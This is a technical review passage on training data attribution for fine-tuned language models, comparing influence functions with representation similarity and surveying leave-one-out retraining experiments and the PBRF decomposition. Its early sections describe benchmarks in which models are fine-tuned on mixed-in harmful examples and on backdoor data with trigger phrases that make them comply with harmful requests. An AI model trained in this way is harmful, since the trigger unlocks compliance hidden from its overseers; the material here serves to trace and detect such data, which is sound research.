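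Li and colleagues' claim that RepSim identifies nearly 100% of the harmful data in all settings holds only for the top-ranked example. In the 8% mixture, RepSim placed 51% of the harmful examples in its top 20 on Llama2 and only 16% on Mistral.

The class-attribution task used three datasets of 1,000 examples each: sentences expressing one of five emotions, sentences to transform in one of ten ways (such as reversing the word order), and arithmetic problems from ten templates. For each test example, a method had to find a training example of the same class. On Llama2, the gradient-based methods succeeded in 27 to 33% of cases for emotions, 14 to 39% for transformations and 98 to 99% for arithmetic. RepSim's success rates were 88.5%, 100% and 100%, respectively.

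In the backdoor task, the models learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and an attribution was correct if it identified a training example with the same trigger. With one trigger, the gradient-based methods were right in 72 to 82% of cases. With five triggers, their accuracy fell to 26 to 43% on Llama2 and 16 to 20% on Mistral. The Mistral accuracy is about what guessing among five or six equally common classes would give. RepSim's accuracy stayed above 95%.

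### Labels as a stand-in for influence

All three tasks assume that the most influential examples are the ones with the expected label. Li and colleagues did not check this by removing single examples and retraining. The assumption is best supported for the harmful data. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change, but this doesn't establish the influence of any one of them. If 15 of the 20 would have been enough, removing one would change almost nothing, and its correct leave-one-out score would be close to zero.

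Class labels are weaker evidence of influence, because training examples from one class can affect a model's answers on another. When a model learns to distinguish five emotions, training on an angry sentence can shift the boundary between anger and sadness and so affect how the model classifies a sad sentence. The arithmetic templates on reading hours, weekly savings and the area of a garden all multiply two numbers, so training on one could easily help with another.

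Li and colleagues ran one check that involved retraining. For each method, they pooled the training examples it ranked highest for each validation example, then fine-tuned the model on the pooled set. For emotions and transformations, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models than the influence-based selections. For arithmetic, every method's selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

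This check is useful because it measures answers instead of loss. But it tests whether the selected examples are enough to learn the task, while an influence score estimates what removing an example from the full dataset would change. A method that picks the same few examples for many queries also produces a smaller and less varied pool, and could do badly for that reason alone.

The same group's next paper suggests that some of the failures have a simpler cause, unnormalised gradients. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 benign ones and looked at the ten highest-ranked training examples for each harmful answer. On Llama2, only 3.5% of the examples chosen by TracIn, which uses raw gradient products, were harmful, again less than chance. Normalising the gradients raised the figure to 63.5%. LESS, which adjusts the gradients for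 the optimiser and compares them by cosine similarity, reached 90.4%.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* attributes the problem with raw gradient products to response length. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients, so raw products favour short responses whatever their content. The normalised scores still come from the same model's parameter gradients, so normalising should not have helped this much if parameters were simply the wrong thing to look at.

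Normalising did not solve the problem in every task, however. In a backdoor task where 5% of the examples contained a trigger, only 12.1% of LESS's top ten on Llama2 contained it. When the task was to find 100 examples with factual errors among 1,000, ordinary influence functions could outperform LESS. For one false fact in Qwen2.5-7B, 97.5% of their top ten were correctly identified, against 55.1% for LESS.

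### The parameter-distance table

Li and colleagues tested whether parameter changes track behaviour, which they consider the most fundamental problem. They compared the original Llama2-7b with versions fine-tuned on benign, harmful and mixed data. They measured behaviour by the attack success rate, the share of held-out harmful requests that the model complied with, using a separate classifier to identify compliance.

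| Models compared | Difference in attack success rate (points) | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 ± 0.02 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning changed the model's safety behaviour. The harmful and mixed models behaved almost identically, yet their parameters were further from each other than from the original model's. Li and colleagues also found that the parameters kept moving during fine-tuning after the losses had converged and validation performance had settled. The Llama2 percentages are consistent with a test set of 420 requests, in which case 0.24 percentage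 points is a single request.

This is convincing evidence against distance. The continued movement suggests that distance depends heavily on how long training lasts. Sehanobish and Lovering point out that changing $A$ does not change the output while $B$ is zero, so some of the movement may also have no effect if the distance counts $B$ and $A$ separately.

The table also contains some information about direction. If two updates start from the same parameters, have lengths $a$ and $b$, and end a distance $d$ apart, the cosine of the angle between them is

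$$\cos\varphi=\frac{a^2+b^2-d^2}{2ab}.$$

For the benign and harmful updates, this gives $(0.0169+0.0169-0.0324)/0.0338$, or about 0.04. The two updates were equally long but nearly at right angles.

In this experiment, neither the length of an update nor its angle to another update separates the models that refuse from those that comply. The harmful and mixed updates had almost the same effect on safety, but their cosine is about 0.12, roughly the same as that between the benign and mixed updates. The margins of error make all three cosines rough, but there is no sign that the mixed model moved more in the harmful model's direction than in the benign model's.

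An influence score on a loss uses the inner product between a predicted parameter change and the gradient of a measured quantity. The table doesn't test this inner product. Two perpendicular updates can have the same inner product with the gradient. For example, if the gradient is $(1,1)$, the steps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both raise the measured quantity by 1.

Testing influence scores would require another column with each fine-tuning dataset's predicted effect on a measured quantity, such as the log-probability of a refusal. If the predictions were the same for benign and harmful data, the objection would apply to influence scores as well as to distance.

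### Later evidence on distance

Research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, also provides evidence about parameter distance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on two image tasks, fine-tuned it on one of them in many ways, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the other. They checked how well a quadratic curve could predict forgetting from each of several measurements.

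The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variance in forgetting, and a distance weighted by the Fisher matrix explained 58%. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task explained 96%. The Fisher-weighted distance approximates a change in predictions only for small steps, so it probably did worse because fine-tuning changed the weights too much for the approximation to hold. Changes in hidden activations explained 52 to 55%, slightly less than the Fisher-weighted distance.

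The advantage of output measurements is smaller in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language model experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variance. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation for one training dataset but often a negative one for a set of biomedical questions. Each of its correlations is based on only six data points. All three papers measured the change in outputs on one set of inputs and forgetting on others, and a model's outputs can change a lot on the first set without changing much on the others.

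Models whose parameters change less sometimes also change less in behaviour. In *RAFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method kept the weights of SmolLM3-3B 12.6% closer to the original than standard fine-tuning did, and it also preserved more of the model's general abilities. But this is a single comparison, and the two methods differ in other ways that could explain the result.

Sehanobish and Lovering show that the effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on which parameters change. They froze the LoRA matrix $A$ and used reinforcement learning to train just 10,000 entries of $B$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems. Training randomly chosen entries raised accuracy from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training entries whose gradients consistently pointed the same way raised it to 64.2%, slightly more than training all the LoRA parameters. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the selected entries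 moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones.

The choice of entries mattered much less in supervised fine-tuning, the method Li and colleagues used. Training the same model on 50,000 random entries gave an average of 61.6% on seven benchmarks, and training it on 50,000 selected entries gave 61.9%. None of these later experiments measured refusals, so they support Li and colleagues' point about distance only by analogy.

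### Approximation error and the theorem

Li and colleagues also give two explanations that concern the quality of the estimate, one of which is approximation error. By their theorem, when the Hessian $H$ has a rank much smaller than its size $n$, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, with an error of about $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$. The curvature term would then multiply every score by the same number, and influence functions would rank examples as plain gradient products do.

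The proof expands the inverse as a series,

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac{H}{\lambda}+\frac{H^2}{\lambda^2}-\cdots\right),$$

and drops everything after the first two terms. This series converges only if every eigenvalue of $H$ is smaller in size than $\lambda$, and low rank doesn't guarantee that. In a direction with eigenvalue $\sigma$, the exact multiplier is $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\sigma=10$ it is 0.099, while the theorem's approximation gives 10, about a hundred times too much. The theorem's error formula fails too, since it gives 1,000 when the true error is 9.9.

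When the Gauss-Newton matrix has low rank, most of its eigenvalues are zero, and the approximation is exact in the corresponding directions. But a training example's gradient has no component in those directions, so it lies entirely in the few where the approximation can fail.

Such failures can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, the damping is 0.1 and the test gradient is $(1,1)$. If we ignore signs and the factor $1/n$, a training gradient of $(3,0)$ scores 0.30 and one of $(0,1)$ scores 9.09. With $I/\lambda$ in place of the damped inverse, they score 30 and 10.

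Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with images of simulated matrices, in which the damped inverse looks more like the identity as $n$ grows from 128 to 2,048. Such images can be misleading. For example, a matrix of size 2,048 could have 10 as its only nonzero eigenvalue, in a direction spread evenly over all the parameters. With damping of 0.1, its inverse has 9.995 everywhere on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of magnitude about 0.005. The inverse looks like a multiple of the identity, but it multiplies a gradient in that direction by 0.099 instead of 10.

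LiSSA and plain gradient products do agree closely in the retrieval results, usually to within a point. Stopping LiSSA after ten terms may be the reason. Ten terms with a step size of 0.01 add damping of about 10, according to the rule that Wang and colleagues derived for truncated series, and that is enough to hide most curvature.

DataInf often gave different results, such as 39% against 14% for the transformations on Llama2, but it has an error of its own, because it averages the inverses of the examples' curvatures instead of inverting their average. For example, if two examples have curvatures of 0 and 2 in some direction and the damping is 0.1, inverting the average gives 0.91, while averaging the inverses gives 5.24. The experiments therefore show that these particular estimators did badly, but not how well a more accurate influence function would have done.

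### Uncertain convergence

The other explanation is that a fine-tuned language model may not be at the minimum that the influence formula assumes. Li and colleagues computed scores at successive checkpoints. The accuracy of DataInf and of plain gradient products was poor and unstable, and the two rose and fell together, while RepSim did well throughout. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients late in training no longer point consistently towards a minimum, and that the loss may have many minima. (Elsewhere they call the training loss of language models strongly convex, which would rule this out. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's outputs, but not in its parameters.)

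The instability is a practical problem because users of the method must choose a checkpoint. However, it could occur even in a model that had converged. Gradients shrink on examples that the model has learned, so after many passes over a few hundred examples, the ranking may depend on small differences in the remaining gradients. Comparing the scores with retrained models at each checkpoint would help distinguish this explanation from a failure to converge, but Li and colleagues compared them only with the labels.

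### Representation similarity as an alternative

The main argument for representation similarity is that it finds the examples people expect, and finds them quickly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* develops it into a method called RepT, which joins two vectors from one layer: the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. RepT then ranks training examples by cosine similarity. When the data contained 250 harmful examples, between 96.6% and 99.2% of RepT's top 250 were harmful, depending on the model. On Llama2, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

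Including the gradient addresses a weakness of comparing activations alone. A language model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same whatever response follows, so two training examples that give a right and a wrong answer to the same question have identical activations at that point, although they push the model in opposite directions. In the search for harmful data, activations and gradients together did better than either did separately. The combined score is still a measure of similarity and doesn't predict how much the loss or the refusal rate would change if an example were removed from the training data.

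Representation-based and gradient-based methods produce rankings of training examples that have little in common. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods, including RepSim, on 35 LoRA-tuned models. The methods fell into groups by the information they use, and these groups were fairly stable across models and tasks. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a group. Between groups, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and text embeddings.

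Schoenegger and Roth inspected examples by hand and found that RepSim's nearest neighbours on mathematics problems often shared a format with the test example but had no obvious connection in meaning. In general instruction data, both RepSim and raw gradients sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. This kind of similarity might be useful for studying refusals, because it reflects the type of response as well as the topic. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check which rankings were more accurate.

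Similarity has performed poorly when researchers have tested it against retrained models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports LDS results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with test loss as the measured quantity. Similarity of last-layer activations averaged 0.04 over four datasets, while LoGra, an efficient form of influence function, averaged 0.18. RepSim was also weak throughout a controlled fact-tracing benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

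Similarity may look so good in the safety experiments partly because harmful examples resemble one another in ways that most influential examples do not. Sun and colleagues report that activation similarity scored below 0.02 on three general instruction datasets but 0.12 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. On SafeRLHF, an off-the-shelf text-embedding model did as well as LoGra, at 0.27.

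Representations can predict the effects of retraining much better if a model learns them for that purpose. Sun and colleagues trained a small text encoder, AirRep, to rank subsets of training data by their measured effect on test loss, and it averaged 0.26, well above LoGra. They measured these effects by fine-tuning the language model on 10,000 different subsets. Because AirRep learned from test loss, its scores, like LoGra's, predict loss rather than whether a model refuses.

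## Leave-one-out retraining experiments on neural networks

Li and colleagues judged influence scores by whether they identified training examples with the expected label. An older, more direct test compares the predicted change in loss with the actual change after leave-one-out retraining. The best-known experiments using this test date from 2017 to 2023, and their results range from close agreement to almost none.

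### Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang began with a model that meets the formula's assumptions. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For one test image that the model misread, they found the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative. They then removed each of the 500 individually, retraining the model and measuring the loss on the test image each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

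Their harder case was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. It had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. It had not quite converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. This time they removed the 100 most influential images, one at a time, and after each removal they trained for 30,000 more steps from the trained parameters. This is called warm-start retraining, while cold-start retraining begins again from the original initial parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.86.

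Koh and Liang also tried a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. The loss is linear on both sides of the kink, so its second derivative there is zero no matter how close an example is to the kink. The influence estimates were much too large. When Koh and Liang smoothed the kink for the influence calculation only, the estimates for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of leave-one-out retraining. ReLU networks have kinks too, so this result suggested that influence estimates might work for them as well.

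Later experiments repeated two of Koh and Liang's choices that favour the estimate. The first is warm-start retraining, which keeps the new model close to the old one, as the formula assumes. The second is removing only the examples with the largest scores, which tests whether the method ranks those examples correctly but can't reveal an important example that it scored near zero. Some recent tests avoid this second problem. In one, *LoRIF* (2026) fixed the 50 examples to remove before computing any scores and averaged the results over repeated training runs.

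### Removing groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the estimate fail in convex models by removing far more data. They fitted logistic regressions to five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences linking chemicals to diseases. For each dataset, they built up to 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of related examples, such as those with similar features or high scores for the same test case. They retrained the model once without each group.

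The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual effects, was between 0.89 and 0.99. This held for both the loss on a test case and the model's prediction, the number whose sign determines the answer in a two-class model. However, the predicted sizes of the effects were often badly wrong, and usually too small.

The influence formula divides by the curvature of the full dataset, including the removed examples' contribution. When Koh and colleagues recomputed the curvature without the removed group, the estimates came much closer to the retrained values. The same problem made the estimate for removing 1 and 2 together in the averaging example too small, because the formula divides by the curvature of three examples when only one remains.

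Koh and colleagues could not explain the high correlations from theory. They constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the recomputed value could have opposite signs. The good rankings therefore depend on some property of the real datasets, and Koh and colleagues left open whether these rankings would extend to neural networks.

### Deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with Iris, a dataset of four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A network for this task is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so approximating it cannot be the cause of a poor result. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, then retrained from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps after each removal. They used the test flower with the highest loss and removed the top sixth of the training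 examples, at most 25 flowers.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Without the penalty the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. The predicted parameter changes then differed much more in length from the changes that retraining produced. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. In networks with more than five layers, the predicted lengths were a poor guide even to which examples moved the parameters most. The estimate of the parameter change was therefore already wrong before it was converted into a loss.

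Basu and colleagues next repeated Koh and Liang's test on a small convolutional network. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation was much lower for 100 training images with unremarkable scores, which suggests that tests restricted to top-scoring examples make the method look better than it is.

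They then compared larger image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
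|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The estimates are clearly worse in the larger networks on MNIST. The effect of weight decay is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, it improved the estimates for LeNet and ResNet50 but worsened them for ResNet18 and the two VGG networks. Small differences in the table mean little, because a correlation of 0.3 from 40 removals has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.56. The networks also differ in more than depth, so the table can't isolate the effect of depth.

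The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters. Basu and colleagues chose two test images at random, removed the 50 most influential training images for each, and retrained for two more passes through the data. Both correlations were below 0.15.

Basu and colleagues doubted whether retraining was reliable at this scale. When they trained the original model for two more passes without removing any data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. A shift that was the same in every retraining would not affect the correlation, but random differences between runs would, and they saw high variability among the retrained results. The low correlations may therefore come from noisy retraining as much as from bad estimates.

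### A dispute over the retraining procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times. They compared networks with and without weight decay, networks whose weights they averaged during training, and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain, and found no significant effect of width, depth or model type. They attribute the disagreement with Basu and colleagues to the earlier paper's lack of statistical tests.

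However, Epifano and colleagues also changed the experiment. They removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, rather than choosing by influence as Basu and colleagues had, and retrained only the network's top layer. With the lower layers fixed, training the top layer is a convex problem much like logistic regression, so extra layers are less likely to make the estimate inaccurate. Their result is a good reason not to infer a trend from single runs, but it doesn't show that estimates stay accurate in deeper networks when the whole network is retrained.

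The two groups mostly agree on larger problems. Epifano and colleagues trained LeNet, VGG13 and a small fully connected network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed the 40 most influential images and repeated each experiment ten times. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation.

Epifano and colleagues attribute these failures to warm-start retraining. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the model had left the minimum where it started. One example has a weight of about 0.007 among the 150 flowers in Iris but only about 0.00002 among the 60,000 images in MNIST, so such jumps could easily hide the effect of removing one image. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes a related problem, which is that continuing from the final parameters may measure the effect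 of extra training instead of the effect of the removal, especially if the network has not converged. Basu and colleagues had compared warm-start with cold-start retraining and found similar parameters and correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that the match extends to large datasets.

They also object to the Spearman correlation. In two of their experiments its absolute value was about 0.85, although the predicted changes fitted the actual ones well in the first and badly in the second. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. But this flaw makes influence functions look better than they are, so it can't explain the low correlations in large networks.

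Epifano and colleagues conclude that a flawed test is not evidence that the scores are inaccurate, though it is not evidence that they are accurate either. They admit they could not determine exactly where the procedure fails. Bae and colleagues had already attributed much of the mismatch between the scores and retraining results to the starting point of retraining and to incomplete convergence.

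### How a small change grows during training

Two retraining runs can differ because they process the data in different orders. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, removed this noise by keeping the batch order and all other random choices the same. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

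The first experiment compared two runs that continued training from the same partly trained model, one normally and one with a little extra weight on 16 training examples. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates up to that point, at a faster rate initially and a slower one later.

A single direction in parameter space is enough to show why this can happen. Suppose the loss has curvature $\sigma$ in that direction, the learning rate is $\eta$, and the second run gives extra weight $\epsilon$ to an example with gradient $g$. If $d_t$ is the difference between the two runs after $t$ steps, then

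$$d_{t+1}=(1-\eta\sigma)\,d_t-\eta\,\epsilon\,g.$$

When $\sigma$ is positive and the steps are not too large, the difference settles at $-\epsilon g/\sigma$, which is the influence function's estimate. When $\sigma$ is negative, the difference never settles. For example, with $\eta\sigma=-0.01$, each step multiplies the existing difference by 1.01, so 1,000 steps multiply it by about 21,000. A convex model has no negative curvature, but Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about $-5$ in one direction of their ResNet.

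They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the runs. The limit is proportional to the extra weight and grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They had expected it to be pessimistic, but the measured distances grew at the same kind of exponential rate.

In the second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence scores remain useful. They selected 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time by 1/100, and compared the influence scores with the changes in test loss after each step of further training. This gave 512 pairs per step. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples. For BERT, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation for TracIn's gradient products peaked at about 0.3 and then declined more slowly.

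A low correlation can also come from the method of inverting the Hessian alone. The conjugate gradient method, which Koh and Liang had used, gave correlations near zero throughout because it assumes that all curvatures are positive. Schioppa and colleagues had to replace it with a method that doesn't.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can make predictions for only a limited number of training steps, and that comparing them with full retraining is a mistake. However, they changed the weight by 1/100, which is 500 times the change from removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1/50,000 of the average loss). A first-order estimate would stay accurate for longer if the change were smaller. Koh and Liang's small network still gave a correlation of 0.86 after 30,000 steps, so the scores don't always lose accuracy quickly.

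Exponential growth also leaves a run predictable in principle. In the equation above, $d_t$ is always proportional to $\epsilon$, so someone who followed every step could calculate it exactly. *Under the Influence* mentions methods such as MAGIC that account for the steps of training and may match leave-one-out retraining more closely. Averaging over runs also helps. In one experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the correlation was close to zero for single runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds.

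### Duplicate examples

Leave-one-out retraining is easy to understand, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) counts as its greatest strength. But even a perfect leave-one-out measurement can miss the examples that explain an answer. Suppose a training set contains two identical examples of a fact, and a model can learn the fact from either one. Removing just one of them doesn't change the model's answer, so both score zero, even though removing both would change it.

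A model with one parameter $w$ shows how large the gap can be. Two copies of an example each add a loss of $\frac12(w-1)^2$, and weight decay adds $\frac12(0.1)w^2$. With $k$ copies in the data, the total loss is lowest at $w=k/(k+0.1)$. The model answers "yes" when $w$ is above 0.5.

| Copies removed | w after retraining | w by influence estimate | Answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.952 | – | yes |
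| one | 0.909 | 0.930 | yes |
| both | 0 | 0.907 | no |

The leave-one-out effect of each copy is $-0.043$. Adding the two gives $-0.087$, but removing both copies lowers $w$ by 0.952, about 11 times as much. The influence estimate does worse, with a total of only $-0.045$. Koh and colleagues derive a correction for this case. If $m$ identical copies go, the influence estimate should be divided by

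$$1-m\,\phi''\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x,$$

where $\phi''$ is the curvature of the loss on the example, $x$ is its features and $H$ is the total curvature before removal, including weight decay. Here $\phi''=1$, $x=1$ and $H=2.1$. The divisor is 0.524 for one copy and 0.048 for two, and both corrected estimates match retraining exactly. The correction is largest when few other examples share the direction of the removed ones, as happens with a fact that appears nowhere else in the data.

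Near-duplicates and paraphrases cause a milder form of the same problem. According to *Integrated Influence* (2025), leaving out one example removes only the information unique to it, because related examples retain what they share with it. Retraining more times doesn't help if each run still omits only one example. The *dattri* (2024) library, for instance, supplies 5,000 exact leave-one-out models for each of two MNIST classifiers, but if an image has a copy in the training set, the model trained without that image still learns from the copy.

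The opposite problem occurs when an answer depends on two training examples together, such as two facts the model must combine. Removing either one changes the answer, so each appears responsible for the whole effect.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that removing an example changes every later state of the model. Later examples then have different effects than they had in the original run. Leave-one-out retraining correctly measures the total result of the removal, which is not the same as what the example contributed when the model first saw it.

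### Changes in loss and changes in answer

Most of these retraining comparisons measured the loss on a test example. They can show whether influence estimates rank changes in loss correctly for particular test cases and a particular retraining procedure, but not whether the model's answer changed.

The two ImageNet test images had original losses of 2.634 and 0.081. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, as is usual, the extra training raised that class's probability from about 7% to 14% for the first image and lowered it from about 92% to 86% for the second. The model's answer for the second image stayed the same, because the correct class still had more than half of the probability. The first image's loss changed far more, but the model's answer for it may or may not have changed, since 14% could be the highest probability among the 1,000 classes or far below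 the highest.

Schioppa and colleagues did record answers in a separate experiment. They took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the test case's correct label, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more predictions than relabelling random examples did. With the ResNet, the success rate was only 2% better on average. High-scoring examples can therefore help change an answer, at least when they are relabelled and trained on again, but this is a different intervention from removing them.

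None of the leave-one-out experiments from 2017 to 2023 described here measured text that a retrained model generated. BERT only chose between two labels. *Under the Influence* comes closer to language-model behaviour by retraining GPT-2-type models without groups of sentences and checking which of two test sentences each model assigns the higher probability. With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, removing the sentences that contain words such as "anymore" in their usual negative contexts lowered accuracy on 100 test pairs from 86% to 54%, about what guessing would give. For facts that appeared often enough in the same text, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences shows a preference that the loss on one sentence would not, but it does not show what the model would write in answer to a question.

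## Splitting the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into its causes

The leave-one-out experiments measured how much influence estimates and retraining disagree, but not why. Bae and colleagues changed the retraining procedure one step at a time until it became the influence formula, and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each step. They concluded that influence functions mostly give accurate estimates, but of a different quantity from the result of retraining.

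### Five steps from retraining to the influence formula

The initial parameters are $\theta^0$, the parameters at which training stopped are $\theta^s$, and $\Delta=\theta-\theta^s$. As before, $R$ is the average training loss, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the removed example, $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is the damping. $D_i$ measures how much the prediction on training example $i$ has changed.

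| Procedure | What it minimises | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)$ | $\theta^0$ | – |
| Warm-start retraining | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)$ | $\theta^s$ | Warm-start gap |
| Damped retraining | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | $\frac1n\sum_iD_i-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | Non-convergence gap |
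| Linearised PBRF | $\frac12\Delta^\top G\Delta-\frac1n\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top\Delta+\frac\lambda2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | An approximate solution of the linearised PBRF | – | Solver error |

The warm-start gap arises when the training loss has more than one minimum. Suppose we train the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with target 1. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. Without the second example, the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so retraining leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. Cold-start retraining therefore ends at $(1,0)$, while warm-start retraining stays at $(1,1)$. On the input $(0,1)$, the cold-start model outputs 0 and the warm-start model outputs 1.

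The proximity gap is the effect of the damping penalty, which ordinary retraining doesn't include. The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Retraining from that point improves the fit to all the remaining examples, which can change the model much more than removing an example does. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of this extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out.

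Linearisation error comes from replacing the PBRF with a first-order approximation, and solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. Bae and colleagues call only these two parts "errors". They call the other three "gaps" because each is a difference between the answers to two different questions about influence.

### What the PBRF penalises

In full, the proximal Bregman response function for removing $z$ gives the parameters that minimise

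$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The sum penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training inputs. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the last term penalises distance from the trained parameters.

The penalty on predictions is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the network outputs $y$, and $y^s$ is the trained network's output, then

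$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. For the squared error $\frac12(y-t)^2$ it equals $\frac12(y-y^s)^2$, and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. The label cancels out in both cases, so the penalty applies to every change in a prediction, including one that improves its accuracy. Bae and colleagues point out that the penalty amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels.

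*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that both penalties in the PBRF are non-negative and are zero at the trained parameters. Those parameters are therefore optimal before the removal, whether or not training had converged, which is how the PBRF avoids the effect of extra training.

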